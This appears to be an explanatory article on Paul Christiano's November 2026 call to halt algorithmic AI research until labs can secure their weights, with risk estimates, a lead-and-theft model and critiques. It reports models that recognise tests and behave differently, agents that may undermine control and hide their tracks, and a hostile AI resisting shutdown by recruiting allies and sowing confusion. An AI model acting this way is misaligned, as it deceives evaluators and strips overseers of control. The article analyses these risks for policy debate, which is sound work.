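# Paul Christiano's November 2026 call to pause AI capabilities research

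## Background: how frontier models are made and what a pause would stop

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In November 2026, two months after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He wants to pause work on the methods used to train models, whereas people usually take "pause" to mean a halt to bigger models or new products.

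Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where, according to the podcast AXRP (2021), he came to run the language model alignment team. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. A biography in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes his research there as "white-box analysis", which means studying a neural network's internal calculations as well as its outputs. He was technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated frontier models, and is now a senior technical adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

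Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and on the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer. The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and has the final say over new model releases, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). In his government job, Christiano recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that taking the seat was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

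### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier laboratories, companies that train the most capable AI models. Each model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called the model weights. Training means finding good values for the weights, and once it ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model.

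Developers do most of the work of making a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer a little more probable. The computers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly just continues text.

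Reinforcement learning then makes the model more useful. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs the code. No program can check whether an explanation is helpful or a refusal sensible, so RLHF relies on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices and then does the grading. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to work through long tasks with little supervision. Christiano's worry about control starts with reinforcement learning, because it may produce systems that pursue reward in ways nobody wanted.

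The *International AI Safety Report* found that since early 2025 gains in ability had come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from size. A halt to improving training algorithms would therefore have to cover both stages of training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano named both.

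### Computing power, data and algorithms

AI progress comes from more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its continually updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

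The effect of better algorithms is harder to see, but a small public contest illustrates it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, always on the same eight chips. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI abilities, reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Matching that with the original code would have required about 250 chips, even if the work had divided among them perfectly.

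Researchers express this as "effective compute", which is the computing power a developer has multiplied by the gain from better methods. The speedrun overstates the effect a bit, because part of the 31-fold gain came from keeping the chips busier rather than from needing less arithmetic, and because tricks that work on a tiny model may fail on a large one. But full-size models also need less computation as methods improve. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training computation, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

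The speed of this algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. After three years, matching the result of a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would take about 5,000 chips at the first rate and 100 at the second.

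Epoch AI also doubts that "algorithmic" is the right word for these gains. Much of the measured gain may come from cleaner and better-chosen training data, including text written by other models. Some of the rest comes from a few inventions that help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Both points complicate a halt to algorithmic research, because a laboratory that froze its algorithms might keep much of its pace of progress by improving its data, and would keep gaining from its existing inventions if it added chips.

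### What a thief can carry off

A model's weights are stored in a file. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model, without the months of training or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system, and nobody can take the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers also cannot recall weights they publish deliberately. A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

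Methods spread even more easily, since a person can carry one in their head. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the speedrun's speedup to techniques that contestants took straight from papers and software libraries, another 3.0 to adaptations of known ideas, and only 1.6 to ideas new to the contest (the factors multiply). One of the new ideas was Muon, a different rule for adjusting the weights. It was published, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it from this hobbyist contest. Frontier laboratories now keep many methods secret, but someone who learns a secret method can still take it elsewhere.

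A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can't advance the state of the art by itself, because it needs the teacher first, but it helps other developers catch up.

Chips can't be stolen the way weights and methods can. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. The largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A developer's lead, the time a rival would need to match its best model, therefore depends partly on hardware, which stays in place, and partly on weights and methods, which can be stolen in an afternoon. A rival that steals the weights catches up at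 once if it has enough chips to use them, while one that steals only the methods catches up more slowly because it still has to train a model.

### AI that does AI research

Much of capabilities research, the work of making models more able, consists of changing the training code, running an experiment, reading the result and trying again. AI agents can do this. In spring 2026 the company Prime Intellect set two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to work on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. They were good at tuning and at combining known methods. When the company required new ideas, neither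 improved on the baseline, and staff stepped in about 100 times along the way. Later models are considerably stronger, and how much of the laboratories' own research they now do has to be measured.

Automating AI research differs from automating accounting because the product of the work is a better worker. If AI systems did all the designing, training and testing of their successors, each improvement in method would give the laboratory more and better researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that feeds on itself in this way. Two things work against this feedback loop: good ideas get harder to find, and experiments need chips, which don't multiply when the software improves. Epoch AI describes the standard way of weighing these forces, a single number for how much software progress a given increase in research effort produces.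 The loop accelerates if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain as well. He thinks the loop might be strong enough that six months of fully automated research would bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer appeared. He expects that to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything. He fears an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people can no longer stop them.

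### Four things people call a pause

A pause stops a specified kind of AI work until specified conditions are met, and its effects depend largely on which kind it stops.

Few detailed proposals would stop all AI work, which includes everything from customer service chatbots to research on making models safer. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) would pause only general improvements in AI capabilities beyond the state of the art, the building of hardware for large training runs, and algorithmic innovations that contribute to those improvements. Work would resume once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before the risk rose, possibly for decades.

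A halt to large training runs forbids training above a set amount of computation but allows research to continue. It is attractive because outsiders can verify that a developer or a country is complying, since a hundred thousand chips and their power supply are hard to hide. However, *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that regulators have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Eventually a dangerous model needs so few chips that someone could train it on an unmonitored cluster, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, such limits would be close to useless.

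Christiano asked for a halt to algorithmic research, which is the input that weakens those limits and that a rival can most easily copy. Laboratories could still sell their existing models and work on security and safety. This halt alone wouldn't even forbid a larger training run with the existing recipe. It is much harder to check from outside, though, since some useful experiments need only eight chips and a minute and a half. It is also hard to define which research should stop. RLHF came out of alignment research, but it is also a better training algorithm that made models more useful and easier to sell. A rule against improving reinforcement learning would have to specify whether future methods of this kind are allowed.

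Customers would notice a pause on releases before any other kind, but it may be the least effective against an intelligence explosion. A laboratory that doesn't release a model can still use it internally, including to build the next one, and outsiders know least about the models that companies use only in-house. Christiano's committee reportedly has the final say over releases.

Pacing, unlike a pause, slows AI progress by rule without stopping it. A rule might make a laboratory wait before using a new model to build its successors, or cap the computing power it may spend on AI research. People who agree on pacing can disagree sharply about pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in late November 2026 for pacing the frontier while calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part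 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Amodei was referring to AI development as a whole. Halting only algorithmic research would be a smaller step, but his main reason for opposing a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, applies to any pause that delays the leader.

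## What Christiano proposed in November 2026

Christiano made his case in public before Amodei and Lifland were arguing in late November. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the nights of November 9 to 11, and Patel published his interview with Christiano on November 16. Christiano said most about the size of the danger in the lectures and was more exact in the interview about which work developers should stop.

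### The lectures in Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, hosts the annual series, then in its second year. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted the opening night at length. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. He said anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military.

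The definition of takeover is about control, so Christiano would count even a takeover without deaths as the end of human self-government. The probability of extinction could therefore be a good deal lower than his probability of takeover. He does think deaths are reasonably likely. Many people could die during the transition, or soon after it if humans could no longer keep their surroundings habitable.

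Christiano said it was hard to put a number on "high risk". If developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He hopes that governments will slow development and that the true risk is lower, but he thinks it stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He places much of the three-year risk after the first year, but still sees meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

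Christiano made headlines by saying that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death is an AI accident. This could be true even if they will probably die of something else. It is still a strong claim, because heart disease and cancer each account for around a fifth of deaths in the United States, and a typical listener's chance of dying from AI would have to be higher than that.

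On the second night Christiano discussed why a government might fail to shut down a hostile system. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported his argument that such a system could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to regain control, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people wouldn't know whether the trouble came from AI itself or from a government or technology companies abusing it. This adds a reason to the definition from the first night, since people might be unable to stop the systems partly because they couldn't agree on what they were fighting.

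On the third night he added that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the tester seems to want. A reassuring test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. He also thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave very little time to interpret ambiguous results.

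Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress will look risky enough for developers to want to slow down, but he fears they won't be able to, because the "brakes are not good enough". His answer was to "slow down immediately" and build the means of slowing down later. Competition is part of the difficulty, because each company can reason that if it holds back, another will go ahead. He said one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation is that the United States concludes that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the important technology.

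In the third lecture, Christiano also proposed a wider program that would need governments as well as companies: more transparency from developers, outside evaluation of their systems, regulation that can adapt as the technology changes, and cooperation between the United States and China. Much of this was in his September statement, in which he asked developers to share their evidence about risk, including how well their safeguards work, and to move toward common safety standards. He wanted the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behavior that outsiders can verify. He also wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. A pause by the laboratories could start before the rest of the program, because companies can stop their own research without a law or treaty.

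### His probabilities and their conditions

In the interview Christiano gave three more estimates. The table puts them next to those from Toronto and from his September statement.

| Event | Period | Estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year from September | 4% | None; all things considered | Christiano |
| Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years from September | 15% | None; all things considered | Christiano |
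| AI takeover | Three years from November | Roughly a coin flip | AI development goes as fast as possible | Wells |
| AI takeover | One year from November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year from November | "Significantly more" than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much | Patel |
| Superintelligence | One year from November | Maybe one in three | Development stays on its current path and nobody slows it | Patel |

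Christiano's coin flip applies only if companies build as fast as they can. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reported him as saying that companies like OpenAI won't. For the world he expects, the only number he gave in November was roughly 10% for one year, with no matching figure for three years.

Christiano's November estimates are fairly consistent with each other. A steady takeover risk of about 21% a year gives a risk of about 50% over three years, since the chance of avoiding takeover is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49. Christiano puts much of the risk after the first year, so his first-year figure at full speed should be somewhat below 21%, which is consistent with his estimate of "significantly more" than 10%.

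Christiano's estimate for superintelligence allows a rougher check. He thinks it has a one-in-three chance of arriving if nobody slows down. If a takeover in the next year could only come from superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% implies that superintelligence, once it arrived, would have a more than 30% chance of leading to a takeover within the year. This is consistent with Patel's report that Christiano thinks no single current alignment method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

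It is harder to say how far he had moved since September. His 15% then isn't comparable to a coin flip now, because the first figure takes everything into account and the second assumes maximum speed. Comparing the one-year figures is fairer, but "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" only gives an order of magnitude. It could even describe his old 4%, which is a factor of four above 1% and only a factor of two and a half below 10%. In September Christiano had warned that his numbers expressed subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model that could give precise or stable estimates. He does sound more alarmed in November, but the figures are too rough to measure an increase precisely.

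In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Christiano thinks it pretty likely that people will need to slow the process in some way, and he sees very little chance of a smooth transition. He told Patel that laboratories' risk assessment and governance probably aren't mature enough for them to notice things going wrong and respond.

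### What the press left out

Several reports repeated the alarming parts of Christiano's remarks without the conditions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, opened with a coin toss over "the next year or so", but Christiano had said three years. Wilkins then quoted him as giving a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. That quote is from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cited, had attributed it correctly, a few paragraphs below Christiano's own remarks. A day after Wilkins's article, 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) also attributed the 20% to Christiano, although it linked the coin toss to the fastest path of development.

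Other errors were smaller. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) omitted the assumption of maximum speed from the three-year warning and dated the opening lecture to Tuesday instead of Monday. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gave the three-year and six-to-twelve-month warnings but left out their conditions and what Christiano wanted done about them. Wells quoted the lecture accurately, but the subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, went further than Christiano did. The headline on Constantin's article turned Christiano's loose comparison into a risk of "about 10%", though the article itself has the original wording.

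EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) was more careful than most coverage, noting that the three-year figure depends on what laboratories do. But it gave the condition as a failure to take "proactive steps", which is weaker than building AI as fast as possible, because a laboratory could take some steps and still move quickly. The article also gave the one-year risk as a flat 10%.

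Christiano's case for slowing down depends on these conditions. He thinks the risk is much greater at full speed than with precautions, and a pause is supposed to lower it. A reader who sees only "coin flip" learns that an OpenAI board member is frightened, but not that he thinks developers could change the odds.

### The terms of the proposal

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving pre-training and reinforcement learning while their security is as weak as it is now. Constantin quotes him as saying "I think they should stop that right now" about improving algorithms that spread loosely even in the normal course of things and that someone could quickly steal. Christiano's main reason is that if the laboratories later slowed down for safety, an adversary could take their models or methods and race ahead. He therefore also considers the present course bad for US national security.

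Christiano objects to improving algorithms that leak. This argument would not apply to a laboratory that could keep its methods secret, though he might have other concerns about its safety. Under his proposal, work on safety, protection against theft, infrastructure and useful applications could continue, and some of it should grow. Gibbs noted that in Toronto, too, Christiano was not asking anyone to abandon AI.

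However, he described the halt differently on the two occasions. In Toronto he said that slowing down would mean "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while developers work on better safeguards. A rule based on that lecture would bar a larger model even if it used today's methods, while a rule based on the Patel interview would let laboratories keep scaling. Most likely, he was giving a general audience a simple picture of a slowdown and telling Patel specifically what he thinks laboratories should stop first. Both versions would require laboratories to give up the next big gain in ability.

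His accounts of when the halt should end also differ. In Patel's summary, it lasts until the laboratories can secure their weights and research secrets, which Christiano thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. In Toronto, he said it should end once the infrastructure to slow down later was in place. That could include more than security, given his doubts about whether laboratories would notice trouble and act on it. Mowshowitz summarizes the condition as both security and alignment being ready.

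Mowshowitz's version would make the pause much longer. Christiano can at least guess how long better security would take, because it is an engineering job, but nobody can do that for alignment. He doesn't expect any one current alignment method to be enough. He expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models cheat them, to help for the next few model generations. Beyond that, Patel writes, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause that lasted until people had solved alignment would rule out the AI help Christiano is counting on, so the security condition fits the rest of his view better. He wants laboratories to pause long enough to make a later slowdown possible, and then resume.

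Christiano made the proposal as a private citizen, so it is not OpenAI policy. His committee reportedly has a say over releases, but he could not use that to impose the pause, because the research he wants halted happens long before a release.

His position on the board has still drawn criticism. Wilkins argued that Christiano undermines his own warning by staying. Dellinger thought it fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight, and added that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, which can use a sense of urgency to raise money. These criticisms concern his motives and consistency, and don't refute his premises about theft and control. He had given his reason for joining in September: he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

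Christiano admitted to Patel that few people in the field agree with him about the pause. He also said that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, it would be reasonably likely to happen. Constantin notes that Christiano didn't say where anyone at either company stands. His remark assumes the hardest part, which is getting thousands of people with large financial stakes to agree. It also leaves out Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models as well. Still, it shows that he thinks the obstacle is persuading the people who work at the two companies. If he is right, they could bring about a pause there once persuaded, and no law or technical barrier would prevent it.

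### What he thought in 2023

Three years earlier, Christiano was promoting a different plan, responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits to test its models for dangerous abilities and to have stated protections in place before it goes further. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an October 2023 essay, he wrote that he had been refining and advocating for the idea. He thought that even early policies such as Anthropic's reduced risk meaningfully, because they made protective measures urgent and raised the chance of a pause if a developer couldn't put those measures in place quickly enough. He didn't regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, because he thought it unlikely that every developer would adopt them.

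A pause was thus already part of his thinking, as something that would follow from a failed test. He expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before any catastrophe. Developers would then either manage the risk or, if their protections were clearly inadequate, stop. On that basis he estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. One reader, in a reply published with the essay, found this figure "wild" because how AI turns out depends so much on how hard alignment is, and a commitment to test carefully won't make alignment easier.

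Christiano also wrote that a full pause, meaning a lasting, global and effectively enforced halt to frontier development that also covered hardware, would reduce risk further than scaling policies could. But he thought it would be politically and practically difficult and have major downsides, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He thought scaling policies could get most of the benefit, that people with a wider range of views could support them, and that they would make good regulation easier to pass.

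His 2026 proposal is much more limited than that global halt. It includes no treaty or limit on chips, and a few companies could start it on their own. Its timing is stricter than that of his 2023 plan, because no further test has to fail first. The principle is much the same: developers should stop when their protections fall behind what their models can do, and he now thinks they have fallen behind. He also now doubts the fallback he relied on in 2023, that developers could pause once the danger was plain, because he thinks theft and competition may take that option away.

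His sense of the time available has changed even more. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Such an AI is roughly what he now calls superintelligence. Three years later he gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within twelve months if nobody slows down. His September 2026 statement was still less urgent than his lectures. In it he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the things that developers could do, and thought that full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the capabilities for such automation within 18 months.

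Christiano attributes the change to recent events. Constantin reports that in the interview he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR about Anthropic. In Toronto he had called the previous three to six months extremely alarming for people who follow the field closely. He thought they had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad happened. He had also long thought it possible in theory that training agents to maximize reward would lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and in his September statement he wrote that recent incidents suggested this was more than a theory. His picture of how AI could go wrong seems to have changed much less. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, it is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have outlined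 in 2016.

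## The reasoning: why a slowdown left for later might fail

Christiano's doubt that developers could still stop once the danger was plain rests on this argument:

1. As AI systems take over AI research, the research speeds itself up.
2. At some point during this acceleration, developers may lose control of the systems they are building.
3. Someone may steal or leak the weights of their models, or the methods for training them.
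4. A rival that got hold of these would not stop.
5. A leader that stopped would then lose its lead almost at once, so the option to slow down disappears when people most need it.
6. Developers should therefore stop now, before they have anything decisive to steal, and use the time to secure their models and methods.

Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying that his main worry for the very short term is the automation of AI research (premise 1). Christiano told Patel that if a rapid intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, people will quite likely be unable to control the systems at some point along the way (premise 2). He also sees a good chance of a leak or theft if a developer builds very powerful AI and then holds it back for safety reasons. The longer a developer keeps a finished model in-house to study it, the more time thieves have to steal it.

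Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that American laboratories justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China. But if someone stole an automated researcher, an AI that does AI research better than people, the theft would erase that advantage "at the worst possible moment" and leave the laboratories no lead to use for safety work. On this view, someone who cares only about national advantage should also want the laboratories to hold back until they are secure.

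Premise 5 doesn't depend much on premise 1. A thief could wipe out a lead even if AI progress were slow and steady. Self-accelerating research makes the threat urgent, because without it developers would have years to improve their security before a dangerous model existed.

The step to premise 6 also requires assuming that security can't catch up while research continues at full speed. Otherwise the laboratories could hire more security staff and carry on. The assumption is doubtful if the feedback loop is weak but reasonable if it is strong, because the models would then become more valuable to steal every month, while defenses against a foreign state take a long time to build.

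The right moment to stop, "before they have anything decisive to steal", is also harder to identify than it sounds. *We're not ready* points out that once stolen weights circulate widely, someone may make the model more dangerous by training it further. The theft of a model that is harmless today could therefore do harm later, which is a reason to secure today's models as well.

### A worked example

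The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real developer's lead. Suppose that the leading developer has just finished a model and stops there. A rival that wants to match it must first rediscover the methods, which takes d months, and then train a model of its own. Training takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. If the leader needed t months for it and has r times as much computing power as the rival, the rival needs r × t months. The leader can therefore afford to slow down for

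d + r × t

months before the rival catches up. With d = 8, t = 2 and r = 5, that is 8 + 5 × 2 = 18 months. If the rival steals the methods, d falls to zero and the leader has 10 months, all of them due to its hardware. If the rival steals the weights, it has nothing left to rediscover or train, and the leader has no time at all.

Now suppose that a better algorithm halves the training time, so that t = 1.

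| What the rival steals | Months the leader has if t = 2 | Months the leader has if t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 13 |
| The methods | 10 | 5 |
| The weights | 0 | 0 |

The better algorithm leaves the leader worse off if the rival steals it along with the leader's other methods. A fivefold hardware advantage gives the leader ten months when training takes two months, but only five when it takes one.

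Laboratories tend to use such a gain to train a more capable model rather than to finish early, so their training runs may not get shorter. But the time that matters for safety is how long a rival needs to reach some fixed, dangerous level of ability, and every improvement in method shortens it. Christiano's proposal therefore targets algorithms that leak. More chips for the leader raise r and lengthen its lead, while an algorithm that leaks removes d and also shrinks r × t.

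The formula is crude because a rival can start training before it has rediscovered everything, and it will keep improving its methods while the leader waits. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, estimates how quickly such improvement could let a rival catch up. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could draw level with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. That rate is very uncertain, so the first figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces the total amount of research, but automated research could speed up their improvement.

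The zeros in the table mean that the rival has a model as capable as the leader's, but the rival still has only a fifth of the chips to run it on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimates that when AI systems do the research, a laboratory with 3.5 times its competitor's computing power and equally good models might work about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because research divides imperfectly among machines. Such a leader could work at roughly half its top speed and still keep level, even after its weights were stolen. Premise 5 is therefore a bit too strong, because a leader with many more chips could still slow down after a theft, though it could no longer stop.

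### What a smaller lead does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies how leads relate to safety, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

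A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That level is also the follower's chance of avoiding disaster, and so the value of its gamble. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e), where e is the fraction of the value it loses when the leader wins instead. The gamble is better for the follower whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader safer than that tempts the follower to cut corners and overtake it.

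With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If theft halves the lead, the safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With no lead at all, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. That last result comes from the simplicity of the model, since no real developer would drop every precaution. The model still supports premise 5, because the size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be, and theft can take that lead away.

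Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know their own and each other's capabilities take more risks than teams that know neither. Spies could therefore do damage just by finding out that the race is close, even without stealing a model.

However, the model leaves out the important possibility that nobody builds the AI. The teams can choose only how carefully to race.

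### Carlsmith on restraint

In his essay, Carlsmith says that safe AI development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Like Christiano, he talks of building brakes. He thinks the case for having the option of restraint is quite strong, but he is much less sure that any particular restraint would work in practice.

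A developer can use its head start to slow down and work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. This needs no agreement with anyone, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Christiano proposes a third option, in which developers use part of their lead now so that nobody can steal the rest before they need it.

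Carlsmith also questions premise 4, that a rival would not stop. He thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. The country does better to race if its competitor is racing, but if the competitor holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that.

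The result here also depends on enmity, e. If Carlsmith's outcomes have the values from *Racing to the Precipice*, and a world where both sides go slowly is worth the average of winning and losing, then racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 − e/2). Restraint is better unless e is above about 0.89, so even countries that strongly dislike each other's victory could both prefer to wait.

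That assumes each side believes the danger is real and can tell that the other is waiting. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless, and nobody can easily check from abroad whether a country has stopped improving its algorithms. Carlsmith expects some countries to continue such research in secret even if they would rather everyone stopped, because they can't rule out that others are doing the same. Premise 4 need not always hold, but a laboratory that leaves its models open to theft is counting on it being false.

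### Whether now is too early

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. He discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This is an objection to premise 6. A pause that people don't understand may collapse when its drawbacks appear, and may make them less willing to try again when the danger is clearer. A month of delay could also be more useful later, when AI systems are better at helping with alignment.

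*We're not ready* also warns that a campaign for a pause now might produce only a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't cover better algorithms or new hardware. Developers could then use these to "unpause". Christiano's halt, as he described it to Patel, would also be partial, but it would cover algorithms and leave out large training runs and hardware.

Each of these points depends on developers still being able to pause later, which Christiano doubts. An AI system good enough to speed up alignment research will probably also speed up capabilities research for whoever has it. Waiting for such a system makes sense only if the laboratories can prevent its theft, and he thinks they currently can't. His pause also requires less public understanding than a pause for alignment would. An employee who considers AI takeover far-fetched can still agree that a foreign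 state shouldn't have the company's weights.

Erdil's second, deeper objection is to premise 1. He doubts that the feedback loop would keep going for long on a fixed stock of chips and data, and gives it only a 10–20% chance of doing so within three years. If he is right, the laboratories probably have time to improve their security while they work, and the case for stopping immediately is much weaker. But even a one-in-ten chance of an uncontrollable acceleration would be a strong reason to improve security quickly, and Patel writes that both men think the world needs a realistic plan either way.

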